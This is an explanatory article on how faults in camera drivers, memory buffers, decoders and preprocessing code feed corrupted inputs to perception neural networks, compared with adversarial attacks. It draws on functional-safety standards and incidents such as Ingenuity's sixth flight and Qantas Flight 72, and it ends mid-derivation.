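# Corrupted inputs from upstream software as a safety hazard for deep neural networks, compared with adversarial attacks

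## The software between a sensor and a neural network

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an optimisation procedure fitted to example data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers use such networks for perception, which means working out from sensor data what is in a scene, such as where the pedestrians are in a camera image or whether a medical scan shows a tumour. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch explain why in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). Nobody can specify pedestrians in all their variety well enough for a rule-based program to always recognise one, but a network can learn the correlations between pixels and pedestrians from labelled images.

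Upstream software is everything that carries, stores, decodes or transforms sensor data before the neural network receives it, including drivers, memory buffers, network links, decoders and preprocessing code. A fault in this software can give the network a corrupted input, meaning one that differs from what correct upstream software would have delivered. Data that is late, repeated or out of order also counts as corrupted, even if every pixel is intact.

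A very small change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and an adversarial attack is a deliberate search for such a change. Safety engineers need to know whether an input corrupted by accident can also lead a working network to a confident wrong output. If it can, an engineer who treats wrong inputs purely as a security matter, and argues that no intruder can reach the camera link, has left out a hazard. If it can do so only very rarely, ordinary checks and reliability figures may be enough.

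### From image sensor to input array

For example, a colour camera may deliver 1920 × 1080 pixels to a network that takes images of 640 × 640. The camera's image sensor measures light at a grid of points. In most colour cameras, a mosaic of filters covers the grid, so each point records only red, green or blue. Software then fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring points. It produces the right colours only if its programmer knew the order of the filters.

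The driver is the part of the operating system that configures the sensor and collects its data. It numbers the frames and gives each a timestamp. In Linux's standard video interface, the driver chooses which clock to use and at which part of the frame to take the timestamp, according to *Buffers* in the Linux kernel documentation. Any program that later combines the image with a radar measurement, or computes a speed from two frames, relies on assumptions about both the clock and the part of the frame.

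The driver and the application exchange frames through memory buffers. To save time, they pass pointers, which are the memory addresses of the pixels, instead of copying the pixels themselves. This is safe only as long as neither side writes to the memory while the other is still reading it. To turn the bytes into a picture, a program also needs the pixel format, the rotation and the line stride, which is the distance in bytes from the start of one row to the start of the next and may include padding. The interface has an error flag for buffers that the driver handed over successfully but whose data may be corrupt, and checking that flag is left to the application's developer.

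In a vehicle or robot, the camera and the computer that runs the network are often separate, and each frame is sent between them as a message. One common format is the *Image* message of ROS (Robot Operating System), an open-source collection of software for robots. The message contains the raw bytes, the height, the width, the pixel encoding, the byte order, the row length and the time at which the camera acquired the image. A receiving program can detect a truncated frame by comparing the number of bytes with the row length times the number of rows, but this check doesn't detect a wrong encoding label. For example, Foxglove's *raw image*, a similar format from a maker of robotics data tools, allows sixteen encodings, including rgb8 and bgr8, which store the same three bytes per pixel in opposite order. Using one label instead of the other swaps red and blue without changing the number of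 bytes.

An uncompressed frame of this size takes about 6.2 million bytes, so many systems compress the video before sending it. A key frame contains a whole picture, while a predicted frame contains only the differences from an earlier key frame. The decoder can rebuild a predicted frame correctly only if it has the same earlier picture that the encoder used. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the frame count may omit frames that remote hardware dropped because its compression or bandwidth could not keep up, so frame numbers don't reliably show which frames were lost.

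Preprocessing code then fits the picture to the network. It brings 1920 × 1080 pixels down to 640 × 640, by cropping, squashing or adding bars at the edges, and computes each new pixel from old ones by some interpolation rule. Normalisation follows. The code turns each whole number p between 0 and 255 into a real number, often by the formula

x = (p/255 − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that colour in the training images. Both operations have to match what the developers did to the images during training. A different interpolation rule or a different μ may be perfectly sensible in general and still be wrong for this network.

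The software outputs the network's input array, here 3 × 640 × 640, or 1,228,800 numbers. The array no longer includes the timestamp, frame number, encoding label or error flag, so it has no field that would show if an assumption failed somewhere along the path.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that developers typically run neural networks in large frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, on a full operating system such as Linux and with several third-party libraries. They add that the makers of those frameworks did not follow safety-related programming practices. Response times also vary a good deal, because the designers optimised the average case rather than the worst. Nesti and colleagues are mainly concerned with intruders and timing, but a large code base of this kind is also hard to clear of ordinary bugs.

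### What the network computes

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, set out the arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies the values v from the layer before it by its weights w, which are the numbers that training fitted, and adds a constant b, the bias:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

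The network then applies an activation function to u. The most popular one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps u if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the label is the class with the largest score. Many networks also apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of these powers, so that the outputs add up to 1. Developers commonly read these outputs as probabilities.

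A neural network multiplies and adds the numbers in any array of the right shape in the same way, whether or not the array is a picture, and some score is always the largest or tied for largest. Huang and colleagues give weights for a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and all biases at zero. Calculated by hand, the values in the second hidden layer are (3, 0, 8) for the input (0, 1). Swapping the two inputs changes these values to (8, 12, 0). If the order is kept but the scaling is omitted, the input becomes (0, 255) and the values become (765, 0, 2040).

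The missing scale factor also helps explain misplaced confidence. In a ReLU network without biases, an input ten times as large gives scores ten times as large. If the scores for two classes are 2 and 1, softmax gives the leading class 73%, but if they are 20 and 10, it gives 99.995%. Confidence has gone up even though the input is now far from anything in the training data. More generally, Willers and colleagues report that networks with ReLU and softmax can produce arbitrarily high probabilities for data far from the training data, and that they tend to be overconfident anyway.

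An object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds in an image, can return no boxes. A braking function that receives this empty list will treat it as an empty road, not as a sign that the detector rejected the image. Developers can add a component that rejects nonsensical inputs, but they have to build it separately because the network's arithmetic does not include such a check.

### Faults, errors and failures

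Engineers who study dependability distinguish between faults, errors and failures, as defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause of an error, such as a wrong line of code or a damaged memory cell. An error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result and may lead to a failure. A failure happens when the error reaches the boundary of a component and makes the component's service to others incorrect.

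Suppose a programmer writes preprocessing code for the colour order of one camera, and a later model of the camera uses the opposite order. The fault stays dormant until somebody installs the new camera. Memory then holds arrays with red and blue swapped, which is the error, and the preprocessing fails when it passes one of them to the network. A component's failure is an external fault for whatever depends on it, so the chain starts again in the next component. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault does harm only where there is a vulnerability, an internal fault that makes the harm possible. On that reading, the network's sensitivity to odd inputs is the vulnerability, and the corrupted input exploits it.

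A failure may affect the content of the data or its timing, and the component may or may not report it. If a driver crashes and delivers no frames, other software can notice fairly easily. A frame with wrong content is much harder to catch if it has the right size and arrives on time without any warning.

Standards also distinguish systematic failures from random hardware failures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's standard ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and includes both kinds of failure in functional safety. A systematic fault is a defect in specification, design or code that recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur; eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES* describes the resulting failure as deterministic. A random hardware fault is a physical event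 that happens at an unpredictable time, such as a single memory bit flipping. Engineers can express its rate in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours, as Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* explains.

Random hardware faults and software bugs can both corrupt an input, but a decoder bug has no natural failure rate in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation). It corrupts the image whenever a certain kind of stream arrives, and a second copy of the same decoder will corrupt it in the same way. Even a deterministic bug can be hard to reproduce. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software depend on intricate combinations of internal state and external requests that rarely occur.

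### Adversarial examples and attacks

The survey by Huang and colleagues describes adversarial examples as mismatches between human and network decisions. It keeps the name for historical reasons, although such a mismatch "does not necessarily involve an adversary". The definition starts from an image x that a human and the network classify alike. An adversarial example is a second image within a chosen distance d of x that the human classifies as before but the network classifies differently. The distance can be the largest change in any one pixel value, the number of changed pixels, or the Euclidean distance between the two arrays.

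In one of their examples, a network classifies a green traffic light as red after a single pixel is changed. In another, two misspelt words change the classification of a medical record from positive to negative. They say misspellings are very common in medical records.

An adversarial attack is one way to produce such an example. The attacker searches for a perturbation, which is the difference between the input the network receives and the input it should have received. Upstream software can produce a perturbation without any search. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, an attack is a malicious external fault, and a corrupted input is, from the network's side, a non-malicious one. These definitions do not establish how likely an accident is to produce a perturbation that an attacker would have to search for.

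Some corrupted inputs are not adversarial examples. If a decoder reduces a frame to grey blocks, a person cannot classify it any better than the network can. A sharp frame that arrives two seconds late is not an adversarial example either, because a person and the network would agree about what it shows, though both would be wrong about the current state of the road.

### The safety case and the limits of the subject

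Engineers have to deal with all this in the safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses a defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 among the disasters that led to the practice. Under the ASEMS guidance, part of the purpose of a safety case is to document that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Because this covers only identified risks, the argument will omit any way of corrupting the input that nobody thought of.

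The hazard is that upstream software passes wrong data to a network that is stored and executed correctly. Upstream software includes software inside the camera, which also transforms the data before it reaches the network. The hazard excludes flipped bits in the weights, which leave the input data correct but change the network from the one its developers tested. It also excludes dirty lenses and altered road signs, because in those cases the upstream software accurately delivers what the sensor measured, but the measurement or the scene is misleading.

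Willers and colleagues similarly distinguish patches that an attacker places in the scene from noise that the attacker adds to the raw sensor data inside the vehicle. They are particularly interested in patches, which scale better because the attacker does not have to hack into each vehicle. This reasoning does not apply to accidents, because a systematic fault in the upstream software needs no intruder. The manufacturer installs the software, and the fault with it, in every vehicle that runs the same version.

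## Faults in moving and storing sensor data

A camera frame should reach the preprocessing code unchanged, in order and on time. Functional-safety standards list the ways this can go wrong. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, defines eleven communication faults in its *Requirements on E2E* (2020). The document refers to annex D of ISO 26262 part 6, the part on software. The table gives seven of these faults, with a typical software defect for each.

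| Fault | Example of a software defect | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Copying code stops early and leaves old bytes in the rest of the buffer | A picture with a wrong lower part |
| Loss | The receiving buffer is full, so the driver discards a frame | No new picture until the next frame arrives |
| Delay | Frames wait in a queue because the network is slower than the camera | An intact picture of an earlier scene |
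| Repetition | The driver has no new frame ready and hands over the last one again | The same picture twice |
| Wrong sequence | Two parallel tasks forward frames, and a later frame overtakes an earlier one | Intact pictures in the wrong order |
| Insertion | A forgotten test program sends recorded frames on the same channel | An intact picture of some other scene |
| Wrong addressing | A configuration file swaps the front and rear cameras | An intact picture of the wrong direction |

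Only corruption changes pixels. With the other faults, each frame that arrives is an ordinary picture, so a network that processes one frame at a time will produce an output that is right for the picture but may be wrong for the car's situation.

Some networks estimate motion from several consecutive frames, so the order and spacing of the frames also matter. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second while the car approaches a parked lorry at 20 m/s, so that the lorry comes 0.67 m closer between frames. If a frame goes missing and the software still assumes a gap of a thirtieth of a second, the lorry seems to come 1.33 m closer in that time, at 40 m/s. If the same frame arrives twice, the implied speed between the two copies is zero. If two consecutive frames are swapped, the lorry seems to move away at 20 m/s between them.

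AUTOSAR's other four faults are masquerading, a blocked channel, information that reaches only some of its receivers, and information that differs between receivers. The last matters if engineers run two copies of a neural network and compare the outputs, because the copies may disagree even if neither is defective.

### The railway standard's list

EN 50159, the European railway standard for safety-related communication, has nearly the same list but derives it differently. The edition from the Dutch standards institute NEN (2010) starts from the stream of messages that a receiver expects. If too many messages arrive, the transmission system has repeated or inserted one, and if too few arrive, it has deleted one. Even if the number is right, messages may be out of order (re-sequencing), late (delay), altered (corruption) or not from the apparent sender (masquerade).

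Wrong addressing has no separate entry. A frame that goes to the wrong computer would count as an insertion there and as a deletion at the intended computer.

The standard illustrates most of these errors with both an attack and an accident. In its example of repetition, an attacker records the message "Maximum speed: 250 km/h" and replays it while the train is on a slow section of track, or a hardware failure makes the transmission system repeat an old message. The train's computer can receive the same bytes in both cases.

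According to the table of causes in EN 50159, a systematic software failure can produce every listed error except masquerade, which the standard defines as a false message designed to appear authentic. A January 2025 draft of the next edition, partly reproduced in iTeh's *EN 50159:2026* (2026), keeps the seven errors and adds the word "intentionally" to the definition of masquerade. The new edition has been valid as an Estonian standard since 1 September 2026, according to the EVS catalogue (2026).

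Under AUTOSAR's definition, masquerading occurs whenever a receiver accepts non-authentic information as authentic, whether or not anyone intended it. If the forgotten test program in the table labels its frames as coming from the camera, this is masquerading under AUTOSAR's definition but only an insertion under the railway standard's. An engineer who hands all masquerading to the security team could therefore overlook an accidental case.

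The railway standard claims that its list of errors is exhaustive. In a second analysis, its committee worked forwards from causes such as cabling errors, lightning and faulty software upgrades, and found no error that the first analysis had missed. Since the same committee did both analyses, their agreement is only modest evidence that the list is complete. The table of causes contains no probabilities, which the standard leaves to each project's analysis.

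Corruption can also be harder to detect in images. The standard's example is a message that changes by accident into another formally correct message. A receiver can at least reject a speed limit of 900 km/h as absurd, but a byte in an ordinary 8-bit image can take any value from 0 to 255, so almost every corrupted image is formally correct.

EN 50159 covers only the transmission system, while EN 50129 covers threats to the equipment at either end. A frame can therefore pass every check on the link and then become corrupted in the receiving computer's memory.

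### Faults in memory

Much the same list applies inside a single computer. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source vehicle software project, includes corruption, repetition, loss and delay between two software functions. It also covers data that one function passes to another in a call or through a shared variable. Pointers to frame buffers are data of this kind. The examples below use a 1920 × 1080 greyscale frame with one byte per pixel.

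The driver may reuse a buffer before the preprocessing code has finished reading it. Suppose the code reads the 1,080 rows of a frame from top to bottom in 20 ms. Five milliseconds into the read, the driver starts writing the next frame into the same buffer, also from the top, and takes 10 ms to write it. The driver moves twice as fast, so it catches up with the code at row 540, 10 ms after the reading began. By then the code has copied the upper half of the old frame, and it goes on to copy the lower half of the new one.

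The result is a torn frame, which joins parts of two pictures. If the car is turning and the scene moves 20 pixels sideways between frames, a pedestrian who straddles row 540 appears with head and shoulders shifted 20 pixels sideways from the legs. The frame's single timestamp can be right for only one of the halves. If the car and everything around it are standing still, the two halves match and nobody notices the fault.

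Testing can easily miss this defect. If the preprocessing code normally reads a frame in 4 ms, it finishes before the driver starts to write, and the output is correct. The fault appears only when another program uses enough processor time to slow the reading. That might happen on a crowded street with many objects to track, but never in the laboratory.

A row-length mismatch, by contrast, damages every frame. Some drivers pad each row so that the next one starts at a convenient memory address. Suppose the driver stores 1,920 pixels and then 64 bytes of padding, so that rows start 1,984 bytes apart, but the preprocessing code assumes 1,920. The first row comes out correctly. For the second row, the code starts 64 bytes too early, in the padding, and the picture shifts 64 pixels to the right. The third row shifts by 128 pixels, and in general

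shift after r rows = (1,984 − 1,920) × r = 64r bytes

This shears the image. A vertical lamp post becomes a nearly horizontal streak, and the pattern repeats every 31 rows, because 31 × 1,920 equals 30 × 1,984. If the mismatch were only one byte per row, vertical edges would lean at 45 degrees and much of the scene would still be recognisable.

The direction of the mistake affects how easily somebody will find it. In this example the code reads 2,073,600 bytes from a buffer of 2,142,720 bytes, so it stays inside the buffer and the operating system doesn't stop it. If the driver had stored the rows without padding and the code had assumed 1,984 bytes per row, the code would have read about 69,000 bytes past the end of the buffer. That might have crashed the program, which developers would notice sooner than a bad picture that nobody displays.

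A stray write can come from software that has nothing to do with images. For example, a logging program with a wrong pointer might write 4,096 bytes of text into the frame buffer. Rows are stored one after another in memory, so these bytes cover a little over two rows and form a thin stripe across the picture. A display program that draws a 64 × 64 pixel icon into the wrong buffer also changes 4,096 bytes, but they form a square. When preprocessing reduces the picture to a third of its width and height, the stripe shrinks to about one row or disappears, depending on the interpolation rule, while the square remains as a block of about 21 × 21 pixels.

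Operating systems normally prevent programs from accessing each other's memory. However, programs often share image buffers on purpose, and code inside a device driver may be able to write almost anywhere. A bug in a logging function can then affect braking. To rule this out, safety standards require freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one software element cannot cause a safety-related element to fail.

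Studies of camera failures may omit faults in moving and storing image data. *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, by Ceccarelli and Secci, lists failures from a broken lens to missing colour reconstruction in the camera's own image processor, but not torn frames, row-length mismatches or stray memory writes.

### Stale frames

A stale frame is an old frame that the software treats as current. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 5 m in 200 ms. If its software uses a frame that is 200 ms old, a stationary vehicle 30 m ahead appears to be 35 m ahead. A car that is turning at 20 degrees a second turns 4 degrees in those 200 ms, which misplaces an object 30 m away sideways by about 2 m, more than half the width of a typical lane.

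Every pixel in a delayed frame is valid, and the network's output is correct for the moment when the camera took the picture. The delay does not change the network's confidence either. Developers usually measure accuracy on stored images. Such a test cannot reveal the fault, because it compares the output with what the image shows, not with where things are when the car acts on the output.

An ordinary queue can cause a steady delay. Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second and the network processes 25, or one every 40 ms. The queue grows by five frames a second. If it has room for five frames, it is full after one second, and from then on each frame waits about 5 × 40 = 200 ms. The software also has to discard one frame in six, so loss and delay occur together. (According to NEN's text of the railway standard, the standard's message errors are not mutually exclusive.) The network still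 receives a new frame every 40 ms, so a check for new frames passes every time.

AUTOSAR describes a way for a receiver to limit the age of the data it stores. The receiver gives each valid message an age of zero on arrival and adds one to the age of each stored message every time it checks for new data. It may use a message only while the message's age is below a limit N, which is the permitted time divided by the time between messages. In AUTOSAR's example, the permitted time is 160 ms and a message comes every 20 ms, so N is 8.

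This count detects a stopped stream, but by itself it does not detect the delay in the queue, because a frame that has waited 200 ms still starts at age zero when the receiver takes it. To calculate the true age, the receiver needs the time when the camera acquired the frame, measured on a clock they share. Even then, a program between them may replace the acquisition time with the time it forwarded the frame, which makes the calculated age too low.

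### Two incidents in flight

Bugs in self-driving software are common. *BRAUM*, by Gan, Whatmough and colleagues, cites an earlier study that found 499 of them in Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, two widely used self-driving programs. These bugs were spread over perception, localisation, planning and control, so the total does not show how many of them corrupted sensor data in transit. Two incidents in aviation and spaceflight show the mechanism more clearly, because the people who operated or investigated the systems described what the bad data did. Neither system relied on a neural network.

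The first case is the sixth flight of Ingenuity, a small helicopter on Mars, on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how the helicopter tracked its motion. An inertial unit measured acceleration and rotation, and the navigation software added up these measurements to estimate position, speed and attitude. Small errors would have accumulated, so a downward-looking camera took 30 pictures a second to correct them. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where known ground features should appear, and compared this with where they did appear. It then adjusted its estimates to reduce the difference.

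About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost one picture. All later pictures arrived with inaccurate timestamps, so the software compared them with predictions for the wrong moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter began to speed up, slow down and tilt back and forth, with swings of more than 20 degrees.

NASA does not give the size of the timestamp error. If each picture's timestamp was off by one frame interval, the helicopter, at its planned speed of 4 m/s, would have moved 13 cm in that time. A single error of that size would be small, but this one would have affected every later correction, and the control system reacted to the resulting estimates 500 times a second.

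Ingenuity still landed safely, within about 5 m of the intended spot. NASA credits a control system designed to tolerate large errors, including timing errors, and an earlier decision to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. The oscillation stopped once the software stopped using the pictures. A system that depends on a camera to avoid obstacles could not ignore it in this way.

The second incident injured many people. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send wrong values intermittently. These units supply the other computers with values such as airspeed and altitude. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the faulty unit marked the wrong air data as valid.

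Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down in response to false values of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the plane's movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. Of the 315 people on board, at least 119 were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

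The flight control computers checked their inputs by comparing the angles from all three units, and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The algorithm was generally very effective, but it could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart when they came from the same unit. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests during development did not reveal this limitation.

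The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The value could then be a correct measurement of something else, just as Ingenuity's later pictures were good but had the wrong timestamps. Swapped camera streams or a wrong pixel format would cause a similar error in a neural network's input, although the input array usually contains no label.

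The Flight 72 investigators thought that a rare event had probably acted on hardware with a marginal weakness. They considered a software bug and several other triggers unlikely, and they had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. The accident is therefore better evidence of what plausible but wrong data can do to the software that receives it than of a software fault producing such data.

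The ATSB counted three occurrences of the failure in over 128 million hours of operation, or about 23 failures per billion hours (FIT). The unit met the aircraft manufacturer's reliability specifications. But two of the three occurrences involved the same unit, two years apart, and the investigators thought that only a small number of units were similarly susceptible. For those units, the fleet-wide average greatly understated the failure rate.

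## Faults in decoding and preprocessing

Even when a frame arrives complete, on time and in the right order, the network can receive the wrong values if the code that decodes and preprocesses the frame swaps colour channels, scales the values wrongly or leaves the image sideways. The resulting array still has the right size and type. A torn frame may appear only when the computer is busy, but a preprocessing mistake like these usually affects every frame from installation onwards.

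*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) collects such mistakes from engineers who ship neural networks on phones and similar devices. The people who train a network often don't document its input conventions, and another team then writes new preprocessing code for the device. The conventions differ even between well-known image classifiers. MobileNet takes colours in red-green-blue order with values from −1 to 1, VGG takes them in blue-green-red order, and DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. A mismatch causes no run-time error, and finding it can take weeks or months.

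There is no general test for these bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes bugs that crash a program from silent ones, which have no universal criterion of correctness. For example, an image array with the blue channel first is right for VGG but wrong for MobileNet. Tools that examine only the network also help little. *torchtest2* (2026) counts 27 silent bugs in two collections of known bugs. A tool that tests the model could not detect 21 of them, mostly because they were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop or the data pipeline. The sample is small and many of the bugs concern training, so the proportion may differ for deployed camera software.

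### Colour order and value range

Suppose the preprocessing code reads a red pixel (200, 40, 40) in reversed channel order. It becomes (40, 40, 200), which is blue. The red and blue channels each change by 160 of 255 levels, and the green channel doesn't change. A grey pixel such as (90, 90, 90) stays the same. Asphalt and white lane markings therefore look normal, while brake lights and stop signs turn blue. The average of all the numbers in the array also stays the same, so a check on overall brightness that uses this average would pass.

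Qiu and colleagues reversed the channels for several classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy fell by 7–19%. They think the size of the drop depends on how much a network relies on shapes rather than on pixel values.

Scaling pixels to the wrong range washes out the picture. If a network takes values from −1 to 1, a pixel p between 0 and 255 should become 2p/255 − 1. Code written for the range from 0 to 1 computes p/255 instead. White is 1 under both formulas, but black becomes 0, which is medium grey for this network, instead of −1. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy losses of up to 20% from this mistake. They note that recognition still seems to work, so a developer who tries the app on a few photographs may be satisfied.

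Code can also normalise an image twice, for example because the developers built normalisation into the model file and the application does it as well. Take a mean of 0.45, a deviation of 0.225 and a pixel of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1:

once: (0.6 − 0.45) / 0.225 ≈ 0.67

twice: (0.67 − 0.45) / 0.225 ≈ 0.96

Normalising twice causes only a modest error for a pixel of 0.6 because that value is close to 0.58, which the second normalisation hardly changes. The error is much larger at the extremes. Black becomes −10.9 instead of −2, and white becomes 8.9 instead of 2.4, so the contrast is more than four times too high. A developer who checks one mid-bright pixel could easily miss the fault, but checking the smallest and largest values in the array would reveal it.

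Real settings are close to these numbers. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) uses the usual ImageNet means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, with standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The paper puts all the preprocessing in one shared function, which runs before every call to the network, so that separate versions of the code cannot diverge.

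A camera can shift the value range without any software defect. In *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026), the camera on a circuit board produced images with only a narrow range of grey levels, which did not occur in the training data. On dashcam frames with the same low contrast, accuracy was 47.7% on one test and 67.0% on another. A hardware stage that stretches the contrast raised it to about 78% on both. This stage slightly lowers accuracy on pictures that already use the full range, so photographs sent from a PC bypass it. If the bypass were misconfigured, two components that both work as designed would together produce a worse input.

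### Shape, orientation and physical scale

Many phones store a photograph as the sensor read it and add a tag for the orientation. A decoder that ignores the tag delivers the picture on its side. Of the four preprocessing bugs that Qiu and colleagues tested, a 90-degree rotation did the most harm, reducing accuracy by 21–39%. Most of the networks had been trained on altered images, including rotated and flipped ones, but this didn't protect them.

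Code that fits a wide picture into a square array can distort or remove objects. Suppose a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and 180 pixels tall in a frame of 1920 × 1080. If the code shrinks the frame evenly to a width of 640 and fills the rest of the square with bars (letterboxing), the pedestrian measures 20 × 60. If it squashes the frame to 640 × 640, the pedestrian measures 20 × 107 and looks unnaturally thin. If it cuts a square from the middle, it discards 420 columns on each side, 44% of the picture in total, and a pedestrian at the kerb may disappear.

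*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) measured the effect of squashing on networks that were trained on hospital ultrasound scans and applied to images from a cheap handheld probe. The same networks, given the same images, had a mean error in fetal head circumference of 49.45 mm when the images were squashed and 16.59 mm when they were letterboxed. Squashing compressed the head along one axis, so the ellipse fitted to it was too small and every measurement was too low. Averaging more measurements wouldn't remove this error, because it always has the same sign. Preprocessing was only part of the problem, since even the best version left a 6.9-fold gap in accuracy between the devices.

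Medical scans also depend on physical units. CT files typically hold whole numbers, which software converts to Hounsfield units, a scale of X-ray density on which air is −1000 and water is 0. The software multiplies each number by a slope and adds an intercept, both stored in the file. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1024, water is stored as 1024 and air as 24. Code that omits the intercept therefore gives water a value typical of dense bone and air a value close to that of soft tissue. If the next step caps values at 400, all soft tissues are set to 400, which erases the differences between them.

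A wrong pixel spacing is harder to notice, because the image looks normal to a doctor and only the measurements are wrong. For example, if each pixel is 0.2 mm wide and the code halves the image's width and height without updating the spacing, a 10 mm nodule shrinks from 50 pixels across to 25, and the software reports it as 5 mm.

### Differences between training and deployment software

Preprocessing can also be wrong for a network even when the code has no bugs. Developers usually train on one computer system and deploy on another with different software libraries. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of small differences in how these libraries do the same job.

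A JPEG file describes blocks of pixels as sums of wave patterns. The decoder recovers the pixels with the inverse discrete cosine transform, and some libraries use a faster, lower-quality version, so pixel values can differ between libraries. Many video decoders output brightness and colour separately (the YUV format), often with less detail in the colour. Converting this output to red, green and blue also gives slightly different values from decoding to those colours directly.

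Resizing makes a bigger difference to fine detail. Suppose the code shrinks a frame to a third of its width, and the frame contains a white lamp post one pixel wide on a black background. Area averaging turns the post into a dark grey line with a value of 85. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps one pixel in three, so the post is either fully white or missing, depending on its position. Two libraries may also use the same name for different rules. When shrinking an image, Pillow's bilinear method averages over a wider area than OpenCV's.

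*SysNoise* trained more than 20 networks with one set of routines and tested them with others, including four decoders and eleven resizing methods. The table shows the drop in performance for two networks. ResNet-50, an image classifier, normally has an accuracy of 76.4%. Faster R-CNN, an object detector built on ResNet-50, normally scores 37.4 out of 100 in mean average precision, the usual measure for detectors.

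| Changed routine | Classifier, points lost | Detector, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing, average | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing, worst method | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These losses are small compared with those from reversed channels or rotation. The worst case was a tiny classifier for microcontrollers, which lost 9.3 points under one resizing method. *SysNoise* also reports a combined loss of 10.67 points for the detector, but that figure includes changes inside the network and in the calculation of its boxes, so it overstates the effect of corrupted inputs.

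Switching to a technically better routine can also lower a model's score. One ResNet-50, trained on images resized with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method, scored 76.1% when test images were resized the same way and 74.8% when they were resized with Pillow's smoother bilinear method.

Losses of this size are easy to miss in a test. If a network classifies 80% of 500 test images correctly, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point loss could be due to chance. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If a new decoder makes eight right answers wrong and seven wrong answers right in a set of 100 images, accuracy falls by only one point although fifteen answers have changed. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites experiments by Cidon and colleagues on mobile devices in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on one or more device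 models, with image compression and the camera's own processing among the main reasons. Individual answers matter more for safety than the average, because whether a car brakes depends on how the network classifies the particular pedestrian in front of it.

Most of the networks in these experiments are old designs, but more recent work on vision-language models, which take both images and text, finds similar sensitivities. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), padding an image along one dimension reduced accuracy by 5–18%. Padding along both dimensions added more empty area but reduced accuracy by at most about 10%, so the paper attributes the loss to the image's extreme proportions rather than the amount of padding. Placing the image in the top-left corner was consistently worse than centring it. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that switching between JPEG quality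 settings that people can hardly tell apart can change the ranking of models with similar scores, which is evidence of an effect but not of a large one.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted the coarser faults of reversed channels, inverted brightness and 90-degree rotation in the input of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. All three faults lowered the score by at least 10% in at least two of three trials, which qualified them for the main comparison. Reversed channels did less damage to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, lowering its score by between one and seven points.

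General methods for adapting a network to new data didn't repair these faults. Entropy minimisation, for example, adjusts a network during use so that its outputs become more confident. It recovered 18% of the accuracy that ResNet-50 had lost to reversed channels, and 3% of what ViT-B/16 had lost. *SysNoise* had already found that this method increased ResNet-50's average accuracy loss under a changed decoder from 0.98 to 4.81 points. Adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, didn't help much either, and it increased the losses for four of the five kinds of mismatch in the same study.

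The poor results are not due to missing information. As Li and colleagues show, a fault that only scales and shifts the values can be undone in the first layer of the network. If the correct value is z = a·z′ + b, where z′ is the value the network received, then for a weight w

w·z = (w·a)·z′ + w·b

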